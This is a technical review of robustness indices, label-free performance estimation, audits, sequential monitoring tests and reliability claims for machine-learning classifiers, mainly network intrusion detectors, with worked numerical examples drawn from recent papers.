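*StoreBench* (2026), which tests AI models as operators of an online store, compared seven models under three weightings. The top four models and the last kept the same ranks under all three. Only the fifth and sixth, which were closely matched, changed order.

### The Robustness Index for intrusion detectors

Alatawi (2026), in *Robustness Evaluation and Detection of Transferable Adversarial Attacks in ML-Based NIDS*, proposes an index for detectors whose opponents try to evade them. The test set contains normal traffic, ordinary attacks, and attack records altered to look normal to a detector. The formula is

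Robustness Index = (balanced accuracy + macro-F1 − attack success rate + 1) / 3.

Balanced accuracy is the average recall over all classes, and the attack success rate is the share of altered attacks that the detector labels as normal. Adding 1 and dividing by 3 keeps the index between 0 and 1. The index is then the average of balanced accuracy, macro-F1 and the share of altered attacks that the detector catches.

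Alatawi tested 15 detectors without defences. LightGBM, a boosted-tree model, ranked first, and a small neural network and another boosted-tree model also did well. Naive Bayes and two forms of discriminant analysis ranked lowest. Naive Bayes and linear discriminant analysis lost only 3 points of balanced accuracy when the altered attacks were added, less than any other model, so a score based on losses alone would have put these weak detectors near the top.

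| Detectors | Robustness Index |
|---|---|
| 15 detectors without defences, average | 0.68 |
| Ensembles of ordinary detectors, average | 0.74 |
| Detectors trained on altered attacks, average | 0.80 |
| Ensemble trained on altered attacks | 0.98 |

The rows are not strictly comparable because the detectors use different classes. The undefended detectors label inputs as "normal" or "attack", while those trained on altered attacks have a third class for them. A three-class detector can raise an alarm on an altered attack and still score lower for labelling it an ordinary attack.

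The components also overlap, so success against altered attacks counts for more than its one-third weight in the formula. In the two-class test, altered attacks make up 47% of all attacks, so missing them lowers recall, and therefore balanced accuracy and macro-F1. For a detector that catches 95% of ordinary attacks and has a false-positive rate of 1%, cutting the attack success rate from 50% to 40% raises the index by about 4.8 points, compared with 3.3 from the one-third weight alone.

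A detector that raises an alarm on every flow is useless, but no altered attack evades it, and it would score about 0.58 on the index with this test set. The published recalls imply that both forms of discriminant analysis scored lower.

Alatawi reports the components beside the index and does not offer the index by itself as proof of robustness. Readers can use the components to check the results. For example, the undefended detectors' average attack success rate is 0.41 in the paper's abstract and 0.56 in its text, but only 0.56 is consistent with an average index of 0.68.

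### A weighted score for noise and drift

In *Analysis on Machine Learning Models Robustness Against Noise and Concept Drift*, Pramudyanto, Widiawati and Amin (2026) trained three simple models on the Monday to Wednesday traffic in CICIDS-2017 and tested them on the Thursday and Friday traffic. Their robustness score gives 40% of the weight to F1 on clean test data, 30% to average F1 at three levels of added noise, and 30% to F1 on Friday alone.

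| Model | Clean F1 | F1 with noise | Friday F1 | Robustness score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 66.34% | 65.25% | 46.54% | 60.07% |
| Random forest | 66.12% | 64.60% | 46.06% | 59.65% |
| Decision tree | 66.83% | 55.87% | 47.02% | 57.60% |

Logistic regression lost 1.09 percentage points of F1 under noise. Under drift, all three models lost about 20 percentage points, a relative loss of about 30%.

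The weights hardly affect this ranking. Logistic regression beats the random forest on every component, so it stays ahead under any weighting. The decision tree would overtake it only if noise had a weight below about 5%. The paper prints the formula as a plain average, which doesn't match its stated weights but gives the same ranking.

The choice of noise levels matters more. At the highest level, the random forest beats logistic regression, and a score based only on that level would leave them 0.02 points apart. The study used one random seed, so a gap that small could be due to chance.

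The drift component has larger problems. Friday supplies 60% of the clean test data, so it already lowers the reference figure. Logistic regression's F1 fell from 98.83% on Thursday to 46.54% on Friday. Friday's attack types were also missing from the training data, so the test provides little information about gradual drift.

Even the high scores on Thursday are misleading, because fewer than 0.5% of that day's flows were attacks. Recall equals accuracy throughout the study's clean results, which suggests that its averages are weighted by class size. If so, a detector that labelled every flow harmless would have a robustness score of about 58.0%, based on the class counts, which is higher than the decision tree's.

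### Resilience ratings for positioning and timing

In *How Stable Is a PNT Resilience Score?*, Baweja (2026) tested single-number ratings on simulated systems for positioning, navigation and timing (PNT). The seven designs ranged from a basic satellite receiver to one that also had an inertial sensor, a clock and a ground-based radio source. Each design received seven sub-scores, based on the categories in a US Department of Homeland Security framework. Baweja calculated the sub-scores in normal operation and under four threats to the satellite signal, then ranked the designs under 2,000 random weightings of the sub-scores in each condition.

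| Condition and weights | Weightings that changed the winner |
|---|---|
| Normal operation, all weightings equally likely | 22% |
| Each of the four threats, all weightings equally likely | About 1% |
| All five conditions pooled, all weightings equally likely | 5.3% |
| All five conditions pooled, weights nearly equal | 0.4% |

Under threat, the design with several kinds of source was so much better than the others that the weights rarely mattered. In normal operation, its close competitor was a basic receiver that was claimed to use all seven types of protection. Three of the seven sub-scores depend on such claims. With equal weights, the receiver's index was 0.69, while a design with an inertial sensor scored 0.34 despite being more resilient in the simulated threats. Depending on the weights and the threat, the receiver ranked anywhere from first to fifth.

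Baweja also tried giving each design a maturity level from 0 to 4 based on its lowest sub-score, a method that needs no weights. The best design reached level 3 under three threats and level 2 under the fourth. In normal operation it got level 0, because there was no disturbance to recover from. The other six designs got level 0 in every condition, so the rating couldn't distinguish between them.

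These percentages depend on the designs in the comparison, and Baweja built some of those designs to expose weaknesses in the ratings. The study is a simulation by one author, who works for the company that makes the software. The main patterns held when Baweja varied every simulated input by up to 20%, but that test left the formulas and cut-offs unchanged.

Baweja recommends publishing the sub-scores, the evidence behind each one, the level under each threat, and the range of ranks a design receives under defensible weightings. A single number is safe when one design clearly dominates, but it is then of little use to a buyer.

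### When a score becomes a target

Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good one once people aim for it. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) applies this to benchmarks, which are useful only while the score tracks the ability they were meant to measure. The score tracks that ability less closely once developers optimise for it.

For example, detector A has an index of 0.87 at *w* = 0.3. If its developer reduced its accuracy to 0.64, its current worst, in every condition, its CV would be zero and its index would rise to 0.89. Its accuracy would be lower in four conditions and the same in the fifth.

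Alatawi's best ensemble was trained on the same eight kinds of altered attack that appear in the test, so its score of 0.98 is weak evidence of how well it would handle other kinds. A vendor that knew which kinds an official index included could train its classifier on those and neglect the rest.

*AI Deployment Authorisation* (2026) proposes licensing high-risk systems based on separate minimum requirements instead of a single score, and requiring evidence for every claim. Developers can still tailor systems to these requirements, but they can't make up for failing one by doing better on another.

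### When an index is defensible

An index saves time when there are many products to compare. A buyer with 30 detectors and ten measurements for each can't easily weigh 300 figures, but an index can reduce the list to a few products for detailed testing. *The Trust Paradox* (2026) found that computer scientists use language-model leaderboards as rough filters, even though they distrust the scores. Building an index also requires the buyer to state priorities openly. Without one, the people choosing a detector still weigh accuracy against steadiness, but nobody else can check how.

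For procurement, an index is defensible under these conditions:

- The buyer fixes and publishes the components, scales and weights before seeing the results.
- Every product first meets a separate minimum on each measurement that matters by itself, such as recall or the false-positive rate.
- Detectors that always or never raise an alarm score near the bottom when the buyer puts them through the same calculation.
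- No two components measure nearly the same thing, unless the buyer has reduced their weights to allow for it.
- The components appear beside the index.
- The ranking survives reasonable changes to the weights and the method, or the buyer reports a range of ranks.

*PRISM* (2025) applied the last condition to systems for searching financial documents. When it varied the thresholds and weights in its index, the top and bottom of the ranking stayed the same and the systems between them moved by at most two places. *Global Index on Responsible AI 2026* (2026) calculates its country ranking in 47 ways, with different weights and aggregation methods, and uses the results to give each country a range of ranks.

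If a buyer considered any *w* from 0.4 to 0.7 reasonable, A and B would each rank first or second depending on *w*, and C would always rank third. The index would then justify rejecting C, but the buyer would have to choose between A and B by comparing their results in each condition.

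## Estimating performance when labels are missing

Almost every score described so far requires the true class of each input. Testers working with recorded data usually have these labels, but operators monitoring live traffic seldom get them promptly, and those they do get are rarely a representative sample. Operators therefore use substitute measures, most of which work only under assumptions that are hard to check.

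### Late and selective labels

Labelling an input requires finding out what it really was. According to *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?* (2026), labelling new malware takes either manual reverse-engineering by experts or slow analysis in an isolated environment, and neither scales. Other labels depend on events that haven't happened yet. In *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026) note that a bank may learn of a fraud only from a later chargeback, and that a lender may wait months to see whether a borrower defaults. *Concept Drift Detection and Adaptive Retraining of Malware Classification Models* (2026) describes accuracy, precision and recall as generally unavailable for malware classifiers in use.

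Analysts mostly label what the detector flags. On the live link in the first example, they would investigate 1,094 alarms and find 95 attacks, which gives the correct precision of 8.7%. But the five attacks that raised no alarm are never labelled, so recall appears to be 100%, as it would even if the detector missed half of all attacks.

Teams that retrain their detectors often label the inputs the detector is least certain about. Suppose a detector receives 10,000 inputs a month.

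| Inputs | Number | Accuracy in January | Accuracy in June |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertain | 1,000 | 60% | 60% |
| Confident | 9,000 | 95% | 85% |
| All | 10,000 | 91.5% | 82.5% |

An operator who labels only the uncertain inputs measures 60% in both months, which is far too low and doesn't reflect a nine-point decline. The decline is realistic, since some of the detectors tested with AURORA became worse over time at assigning low confidence to their errors.

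### Measures of input drift

The commonest substitute is to measure how far the inputs have moved. The population stability index (PSI), which comes from credit scoring, divides a feature's values into bins and compares the share of inputs in each bin. If *q*ⱼ is the share in bin *j* during the reference period and *p*ⱼ is the share now,

PSI = Σ (*p*ⱼ − *q*ⱼ) × ln(*p*ⱼ/*q*ⱼ).

For example, if short sessions go from 50% to 60% of the total and long sessions go from 50% to 40%, the PSI is 0.1 × ln(1.2) − 0.1 × ln(0.8) = 0.04.

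Users usually interpret the result using fixed cut-offs, but these vary. *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (2023) quotes a rule that treats values of 0.25 or more as a substantial change, while *Metric Hub* (2026), a library of data-quality measures, sets this threshold at 0.2. Both treat values below 0.1 as negligible.

Fixed cut-offs also don't account for sampling noise. If nothing has changed, the PSI for *B* bins and samples of *n* and *m* inputs averages about (*B* − 1)(1/*n* + 1/*m*). With ten bins and 200 inputs in each period, that is 0.09, and the PSI would exceed 0.1 about 35% of the time. With 100,000 inputs in each period, the average is 0.0002, so the PSI could be far below 0.1 even after a real change. *Asymptotic Divergence-Based Monitoring for Data Drift in Production AI Systems* (2026) replaces the cut-offs with statistical tests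 for PSI and similar measures. It also gives rules for choosing the sample size and a correction for monitoring many features at once.

Rare values can also distort the PSI. A bin that shrinks from 1% of inputs to 0.01% adds 0.046 to the PSI, more than the shift from 50/50 to 60/40 does, and a bin that is empty in one period makes the PSI infinite. *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Credit Risk Modeling* (2025) warns that a single small bin can trigger false alarms. The Jensen–Shannon divergence, a related measure, has an upper limit but is less sensitive to change.

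Even a perfectly measured PSI describes only the inputs, not how well the detector performs on them. In the first row below, half the company starts working from home, and the detector is 95% accurate on both short and long sessions. The second row is the ten-flow example, in which attackers adopted the technicians' remote-administration tool.

| Change | PSI | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Long sessions rise from 50% to 80% of traffic | 0.42 | Stays at 95% |
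| Features stay the same, two true classes change | 0 | Falls from 80% to 60% |

Leest and colleagues report that engineers rely on drift measures even though these correlate only weakly with losses in performance. However, *ADAPT* (2025) found that covariate shift and concept drift both grew over time on two Android malware datasets, so a rising PSI there would have coincided with a real loss in performance. A sudden jump in PSI is a good reason to check for a broken data feed and to label some more inputs, but it does not show how many errors the detector is making.

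### Why every label-free estimate needs an assumption

Some methods go further and estimate accuracy itself, using old labelled data and new unlabelled inputs. No such method can work in every case. Suppose two companies have the same old labelled data and run the same detector, which in one month receives the same 1,000 flows at both and raises the same alarms. It makes 50 wrong predictions at the first company and 250 at the second, because attackers at the second use a tool that only technicians use at the first. Accuracy is 95% at the first company and 75% at the second, but any label-free method receives the same data from both and must give them the same estimate. An estimate of 85% is off by 10 points at both, and any other estimate is off by more at one of them.

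Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, prove that the accuracy of an arbitrary classifier on new data can be determined only if the assumptions about the shift, together with the old data and the new inputs, leave just one possible P(y|x). The same difficulty appears in error bounds for learning under shift, which contain a term relating the old labels to the new ones. *Multiaccuracy as an Error Benchmark for Learning with Distribution Shift* (2026) notes that this term can't generally be estimated without labels from the new data.

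The result also applies to methods meant to detect concept drift without labels, such as the control-chart algorithm in *Flexible and Efficient Drift Detection without Labels* (Tan, Shih and colleagues, 2025). These methods can detect drift only if it changes the inputs or the classifier's outputs.

### Reweighting old results

If the shift is purely covariate shift, P(y|x) hasn't changed, so the operator can estimate current accuracy by reweighting the old labelled data. Each old input *x* gets the weight *p*(*x*)/*q*(*x*), its current frequency divided by its old frequency, and the weighted share of correct predictions is the estimate. Suppose a detector classifies 98% of short sessions and 80% of long ones correctly, and long sessions rise from 10% to 40% of traffic. Its estimated accuracy falls from 96.2% to 0.6 × 98% + 0.4 × 80% = 90.8%.

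Reweighting works only if every kind of new input also appears in the old data. Kinds that are rare in the old data make the estimate noisy, because a few examples can carry much of the weight. For example, if 100 of 1,000 old sessions were long but 40% of new sessions are, those 100 sessions supply 40% of the weight.

Leest and colleagues show what happens when the first assumption fails. They trained a model to predict which users of a music service would cancel, then simulated a real drop in user activity and, separately, a data pipeline fault that recorded zero activity for a random half of users. The table gives the average error in the estimated F1. Optimal transport, the second method, matches each new record to an old labelled one on the assumption that the recorded features changed but the true classes did not.

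| Change | Assume F1 is unchanged | Reweighting | Optimal transport |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users less active | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| Pipeline fault | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

Each method was accurate only for the change it assumes. When both changes occurred together, assuming no change gave the smallest error. After the fault, reweighting treated users with missing records as inactive and therefore likely to cancel. A network sensor that starts reporting zero bytes could mislead an operator in the same way. Leest and colleagues propose monitoring the pipeline so the operator can reproduce known faults on old labelled data before reweighting for changes in the population. This generally improved the estimates, but it covers only faults that the monitoring can detect.

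Under label shift, P(x|y) stays fixed and only the base rate changes. Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, use the classifier's own outputs to estimate the new class mix. With two classes, a detector with recall *r* and false-positive rate *f* raises alarms on a share *a* = π*r* + (1 − π)*f* of inputs, so the base rate is

π = (*a* − *f*)/(*r* − *f*).

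On the live link, the alarm rate *a* is 1.094%, the recall *r* is 95% and the false-positive rate *f* is 1%, which gives the correct base rate of 0.1%. The operator can then calculate that precision is 8.7% without labelling anything. The method requires *r* and *f* to differ, because if they are equal, the alarm rate is the same whatever the class mix.

When attacks are rare, a small violation of the assumption causes a large error. Suppose harmless traffic changes so that the false-positive rate rises to 1.5%. The alarm rate rises to 1.59%, and the formula attributes the extra alarms to attacks, giving an estimated base rate of 0.63% and an estimated precision of 38%, when the true precision has fallen to 6%. Confidence intervals do not correct for this kind of bias. *Efficient Inference under Label Shift in Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2025) reports a simulation in which the nominal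 95% interval of one biased estimator contained the true value in only 22% of runs.

The inputs alone may not show whether covariate shift or label shift is the right assumption. Suppose a detector classifies long sessions as attacks and short ones as harmless. In the old data, half the sessions are attacks, 90% of attacks and 30% of harmless sessions are long, and accuracy is 80%. The share of long sessions then rises from 60% to 80%. Under covariate shift, accuracy falls to 77.5%. Under label shift, it rises to 86.7%, because attacks have become more common and the detector classifies them more accurately than harmless sessions.

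### Confidence and agreement

Neural networks usually attach a confidence to each prediction. If confidence is well calibrated, predictions made with 90% confidence are right 90% of the time, and average confidence estimates accuracy. Shifts often break this calibration and leave the model too confident. Garg and colleagues propose a correction, average thresholded confidence:

1. Measure the error rate on old labelled data that the model was not trained on.
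2. Find the confidence threshold that leaves the same share of those inputs below it.
3. Count the share of new inputs below that threshold and use it as the estimated error rate.

If a detector is wrong on 5% of old flows, and 5% of old flows have a confidence below 0.70, the threshold is 0.70. If 12% of this month's flows fall below 0.70, the estimated accuracy is 88%. The flows below the threshold don't have to be the ones the detector gets wrong, but their share must still equal the error rate after the shift.

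Garg and colleagues tested this on standard image and text benchmarks. *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* (Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues, 2026) tested it on corrupted photographs and on skin images from several institutions, with some classes much rarer than others. *Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments* (Zang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) used recordings from a coastal radar whose background echoes change with the sea. Each of eight detectors was trained on one recording and tested on 70 others.

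| Test | Quantity estimated | Average error, percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Garg and colleagues, standard benchmarks | Accuracy | 1–7 |
| Garg and colleagues, subpopulations absent from training | Accuracy | 7–18 |
| Li and colleagues, 197 shifts | Accuracy | 4.4 |
| Zang and colleagues, two classes | Error rate | 27 |

The second row is a warning for intrusion detection, where new attack types are new subpopulations. The radar figure is high partly because Zang and colleagues gave equal weight to each band of true error rates, so that the many recordings with few errors would not dominate the average. The pattern is still dangerous, because the method underestimated the error rate most when the detector performed worst.

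Accuracy is also the easiest measure to estimate. Li and colleagues used several confidence-based methods to estimate F1 for each class, and the error averaged 21 points. Models tend to be overconfident about common classes and underconfident about rare ones, and a single correction for all classes can't fix both. Separate corrections for each class reduced the error in F1 to 14 points and the error in recall from 20 points to 15. A 15-point error is still too large to show whether a detector's recall has fallen from 95% to 85%.

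Zang and colleagues' own method had an error of 2 to 4 points on the same two-class radar data. It measures the distance between the detector's output probabilities and the class labels in the training data, so it depends on the class mix staying roughly the same. If attacks rose from 10% to 30% of traffic, a perfect detector's outputs would no longer match the training labels, and the method would estimate an error rate of about 20%.

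Agreement between models can also be used to estimate accuracy, and measuring it takes no labels. Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Agreement-on-the-Line*, studied shifts for which models' accuracy on shifted data is linearly related to their accuracy on unshifted data. They found that the share of inputs on which two neural networks give the same prediction follows nearly the same line. An operator can therefore fit the line to the agreement between many pairs of networks and use it to estimate a network's accuracy on shifted data from its accuracy on unshifted data. For example, if the line has a slope of 0.8 and an intercept of −0.2 on the probit scale, an unshifted accuracy of 95% gives an estimated shifted accuracy of Φ(0.8 × 1.645 − 0.2) ≈ 87%.

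The average error was between 0.3 and 3.9 points on eight datasets where the linear relationship held, and about 5 points on two where it did not. Unlike with the other methods, the operator can partly check this one by seeing whether the agreement points lie on a line. But the slopes matched only for neural networks, and many intrusion detectors use decision trees. The operator also needs several models, although Baek and colleagues got good results with copies saved during a single training run. And if the true classes change while the inputs stay the same, the models agree exactly as often as before, so the method detects no loss.

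*Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026) combines the deployed model's predictions with those of a large general-purpose model and uses the result in place of true labels. This helps only to the extent that the general-purpose model is correct on inputs that the deployed model gets wrong.

### Random audits

A random audit avoids these assumptions. The operator draws inputs at random from all the traffic, regardless of alarms or the classifier's confidence, and has analysts label them. At 90% accuracy, 500 labelled inputs give a 95% confidence interval of about ±2.6 percentage points, whatever kind of shift has occurred. Halving the interval takes four times as many labels. The labels have to be correct, and the result describes the period the inputs came from, which may be weeks before the analysts finish.

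When attacks are rare, a simple audit finds too few of them to measure recall. Auditing alarms and unflagged flows separately gives a good estimate of precision but not of recall. If analysts label 500 of the 98,906 unflagged flows on the live link and find no attacks, up to 0.6% of all the unflagged flows, or about 590, could still be attacks. Recall could then be anywhere from 14% to 100%.

The operator can get a more precise estimate from the same effort by sampling suspicious flows more heavily. For example, the audit might include one in ten of the unflagged flows scoring just below the threshold and one in a thousand of the rest. Each missed attack it finds then counts as ten or a thousand, depending on its group. The estimate is unbiased as long as every flow had a known, nonzero chance of selection. Weighting can't correct the bias in labels collected only from alarms or uncertain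 cases, because the other flows had no chance of selection.

Another way to save labels is to combine an audit with labels from a second model. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, use the audit to correct the second model's mistakes:

error rate = rate by model labels on all inputs + (true rate − rate by model labels) on audited inputs.

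Suppose the detector is wrong on 8% of 100,000 flows and on 7% of the 500 audited ones, judged by the second model's labels. If the analysts find that it is wrong on 10% of the audited flows, the estimated error rate is 8% + (10% − 7%) = 11%. This estimate is unbiased however poor the second model is, but its interval is narrower than one from the audited flows alone only if the second model's labels are good. If, for 5% of the audited flows, the model's and analysts' labels differ on whether the detector was wrong, the interval is about ±1.9 points, as narrow as with roughly 900 analyst labels and no second model.

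### Sequential tests for harmful decline

Repeated audits increase the chance of a false alarm. If an operator audits every week using independent samples, and each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, a detector whose performance never changes has a 93% chance of triggering at least one false alarm in a year. Sequential tests limit the chance of ever raising a false alarm, no matter how often the operator audits.

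*On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift* (2025) uses a statistical method called testing by betting. Suppose the operator tolerates an error rate of up to 10%. The monitor starts with one unit of imaginary money and bets on each audited input that the detector is wrong. An error doubles the money, and a correct prediction reduces it by one ninth. At an error rate of exactly 10%, the average factor is 0.1 × 2 + 0.9 × 8/9 = 1, so the game is fair. A fair game has at most a one in 20 chance of ever multiplying the starting money by 20, so an alarm that sounds when the money reaches 20 units has at most a 5% chance of ever being false.

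If the error rate is 20% from the start, this bet reaches a value of 20 after about 70 audited inputs on average. If the rate is 12%, the same bet tends to lose value, and even the best bet for that rate needs about 1,400 inputs to reach 20. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) also finds that more harmful shifts take less time to detect.

Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, give a version that compares live performance with a reference and allows the error rate to vary over time:

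1. Choose a tolerance, the increase in error rate that would justify action.
2. Calculate an upper bound on the error rate from labelled reference data.
3. After each new label, calculate a lower bound on the average error rate since deployment, using a formula that remains valid at all times at once.
4. Raise an alarm when the lower bound exceeds the upper bound plus the tolerance.

With a 5% error rate on 5,000 reference inputs, a simple upper bound on the error rate is 6.9%. Adding a tolerance of 3 points gives a limit of 9.9%, and the alarm sounds once the lower bound on the live error rate exceeds it. Operators with a fixed service target can use that as the limit instead. Harmless shifts in the inputs, however large, don't trigger the alarm because the test measures only errors.

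Averaging the error rate since deployment delays the detection of late failures. If a detector's error rate is 5% for a year and then jumps to 20%, the average takes another six months to reach 10%. To address this, Podkopaev and Ramdas describe starting a new test at every time step and raising an alarm when any of the tests does. With so many tests, a false alarm will eventually occur, so the guarantee instead covers the average time until it does, which the operator controls.

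Zhang and colleagues use their combined estimate in the same kind of test, which can then raise an alarm earlier under the same limit on false alarms. Their method requires some true labels in every round. Other versions need no labels, but their guarantees depend on assumptions about the model's calibration that are hard to validate.

These tests can't detect a decline until the labels arrive. If analysts need 30 days to establish what an audited file does, the alarm comes at least 30 days after the decline begins, even with a better test.

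## From consistency scores to reliability claims

Audits and sequential tests measure how often a detector is wrong, but a buyer also wants to know what the vendor will promise. A consistency score, such as a coefficient of variation of 0.008 for the detector's accuracy, does not include such a promise. In a reliability claim, the vendor might promise that from January to June, at three named sites and with a specified mix of traffic, version 4.2 of the detector will miss fewer than 5% of attacks. The vendor could support this claim with an audit in which the detector missed 35 of 1,000 attacks, which puts the true miss rate below 5% with 95% confidence.

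### What a reliability claim contains

*Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) describes a "reliability triangle" made up of a definition of failure, a set of operating conditions and documented evidence. Under this framework, a reliability claim that lacks any of the three is invalid. The paper's definition of reliability also includes a fourth part, a stated period of use.

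| Part | In the claim above | In a consistency score |
|---|---|---|
| Failure | A missed attack | Absent from measures of spread, which don't depend on whether answers are right |
| Conditions | Three sites and a stated traffic mix | A list of conditions, without the share of use under each |
| Period | January to June | Absent, or a past test period |
| Evidence | 35 misses in 1,000 audited attacks, version 4.2 | Test results, often without an interval or a version number |

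The failure rate can depend heavily on what counts as a failure. On the live link in the first example, the detector fails about once in 100 flows if every error counts. If only missed attacks count, it fails once in 20,000 flows, or once in 20 attacks. All three figures are correct, so the claim has to state what counts as a failure and whether the rate is per flow or per attack.

John Musa, one of the founders of software reliability engineering, defines a failure as any departure from what users need. In StickyMinds' *More Reliable Software Faster and Cheaper*, he recommends counting failures per unit of work, such as a transaction or a telephone call, because customers care about those units. Course slides from RIT reproduce his table of targets. A failure that costs $10 may happen once every 10 hours, one that costs $1,000 once every six weeks, and one that kills one or two people and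 costs about $1 million once every 114 years. Each target allows an average loss of about $1 an hour.

By that rule, a false alarm that costs $10 of an analyst's time would be acceptable once every ten hours. If the live link carries 100,000 flows a day, the example detector raises one about every minute and a half. The $1 figure is only illustrative, and an operator would choose its own, but the calculation sets a specific target for the false-alarm rate.

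### Operational profiles

An operational profile is the share of real use that falls under each condition. Musa's example is a call-forwarding service in which 17% of the work is processing fax calls, so that task receives 85 of the 500 test cases. He reports that the shares are usually easier to find than engineers expect, because the business side of a company has usage records or had to estimate usage to justify the product. A network operator can measure many of the shares directly, since counting traffic flows by site, hour or load requires no labels.

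With a profile, the separate results combine into one failure probability:

failure probability = Σ (share of traffic in condition *i* × error rate in condition *i*).

The result for detectors A and B depends on how much traffic falls under the hard fifth condition, with the rest divided equally among the other four.

| Traffic in condition 5 | A is right | B is right |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 91.2% | 77.0% |
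| 20% | 86.0% | 77.0% |
| 60% | 75.0% | 77.0% |
| 100% | 64.0% | 77.0% |

B is the better choice when condition 5 makes up more than about 53% of the traffic. The 20% row is the plain mean of the five accuracies, so anyone who ranks detectors by their mean assumes that all conditions are equally common. The 100% row gives A's worst-condition accuracy, which is the right figure only if all the traffic could come from condition 5.

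These accuracies come from tests with equal numbers of attacks and harmless flows. For a real link, the profile needs separate entries for attacks and harmless traffic under each condition, because the classifier's error rates on the two usually differ.

Allocating tests in proportion to use, as Musa does, leaves few tests for a rare condition that may later become common. If condition 5 had 1% of the traffic, it would receive 5 of 500 tests, and the standard deviation of A's measured accuracy there would be 21 percentage points. This would add only 0.2 points of uncertainty to the overall figure, but 13 points if the condition later grew to 60% of the traffic. Musa gives extra tests to critical tasks, and a tester can do the same for any condition that might become common, then weight the results by the profile's shares.

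Attackers can also change the profile. If condition 5 is an overload that an attacker can cause, last year's 1% share reflects only a year without such attacks. The operator should repeat the calculation with the largest share an attacker could produce.

### Profile-based assessment of neural networks

A neural network can misclassify an input after a tiny change, so its error rate on a test set may not describe inputs that differ slightly from those in the set. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers*, apply the profile formula to very small regions of the input space to account for this:

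1. Find the smallest distance between labelled inputs of different classes, and divide the input space into cells smaller than that, so that each cell should contain only one true class.
2. Estimate the share of real use that falls in each cell. Unlabelled data are enough for this step.
3. Test the network on many random inputs in each cell and record the error rate.
4. Multiply each cell's share by its error rate and add the results.

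The method was tested on three sets of points in a square and two sets of images. In the equal-weight column, all tested cells are assumed to be equally common.

| Data | Error on the test set | Estimate, equal weights | Estimate, profile weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Points, main example | 1.80% | 0.30% | 0.49% |
| Points, sparse data | 8.00% | 0.80% | 0.83% |
| Points, dense data | 0.79% | 0.47% | 0.52% |
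| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 2.35% | 10.7% | 3.7% |
| CIFAR-10 (photographs) | 8.53% | 23.8% | 23.4% |

Weighting by the profile matters when errors and use are both concentrated. In the main example, it raises the estimate because most errors occur near the boundary between the classes, which is also the busiest region. On MNIST, it cuts the estimate by about two thirds because the network makes more of its errors in rarely used cells.

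The estimates for the points look too low. The method assumes the data are a random sample of real use, and under that assumption the test error is already an unbiased estimate of the same failure probability. The two should roughly agree, but for the sparse data they differ almost tenfold. Zhao and colleagues attribute the low estimates to the robustness of the networks. Another possible cause is that, in cells with no data, the method takes a majority vote of the network's own predictions as the true class, so a cell the network always gets wrong counts as free of errors.

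The number of cells grows exponentially with the number of features, so for the CIFAR-10 images the researchers tested only the 23,000 most-used cells, about 43 hours of computation at 6.7 seconds each. They also assumed that all small changes within a cell are equally likely, which isn't true of real changes in lighting or viewpoint. The 23.4% is therefore better read as a warning about small changes than as a forecast of errors in real use.

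*Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, an extended version by Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021), covers a simulated underwater vehicle that recognises equipment such as pipes, and a real ground vehicle that recognises traffic signs. Training on adversarial examples lowered the estimated failure probability for the underwater vehicle and both image sets. For the ground vehicle, it cut average precision on ordinary images from 0.98 to 0.81. A robustness score alone would have shown the gain from this training but not the loss of precision, which the results suggest may have made the vehicle less reliable overall.

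Dong and colleagues also work backwards from the harm. They list the hazards of a mission, use a fault tree to trace how a misclassification could lead to each one, and calculate how rare misclassifications must be to keep the risk tolerable. They suggest setting the tolerable risk to match the record of human divers, but point out that few statistics on divers' performance may exist.

### How many trials a claim needs

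If a detector fails with probability *p* on each trial, the chance that it gets through *n* independent trials without failing is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for *p* gives approximately 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. A run of *n* trials with no failures therefore shows, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*. To support a claim that the rate is below 1 in 10,000, the tester needs about 30,000 trials with no failures, and each failure raises the number of trials needed.

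| Failures observed | Trials needed to support "below 1 in 10,000" |
|---|---|
| 0 | 30,000 |
| 1 | 47,000 |
| 2 | 63,000 |
| 5 | 105,000 |

A detector has to be much better than the claim to have a good chance of passing the test with no errors. If its true error rate is 1 in 30,000, three times better than the claim, it has only a 37% chance. At 1 in 300,000, the chance is 90%. A vendor who plans to test 30,000 flows and expects one or two errors should plan a longer test from the start.

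The trials must also be cases where the failure could occur. For a claim about missed attacks, only attacks count as trials, so supporting "fewer than 1 in 1,000 missed" takes about 3,000 attacks without a miss. If 1 in 1,000 flows on the live link is an attack, a simple random audit would need about three million flows to include that many. Testers can use recorded attacks instead, but the claim then depends on whether the recordings contain the same mix of attack types as real use.

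### Errors that come in bursts

The 3/*n* rule assumes independent trials, so it fails when errors come in bursts. If the 30,000 trials are flows from 300 attack campaigns, and the detector catches or misses each campaign as a whole, the bound is 1 in 100 instead of 1 in 10,000.

Errors that cluster in time are just as harmful. A detector might make no errors on 99 days out of 100 and misclassify 10% of flows on the remaining day, perhaps after a change to the monitoring equipment. Its long-run error rate would be 0.1%, ten times the claimed limit. It would still have a 99% chance of passing if the tester took all 30,000 flows from one randomly chosen day, whereas taking 300 flows from each of the 100 days would reveal about 30 errors. Spreading the trials over the whole period is therefore as important as having enough of them.

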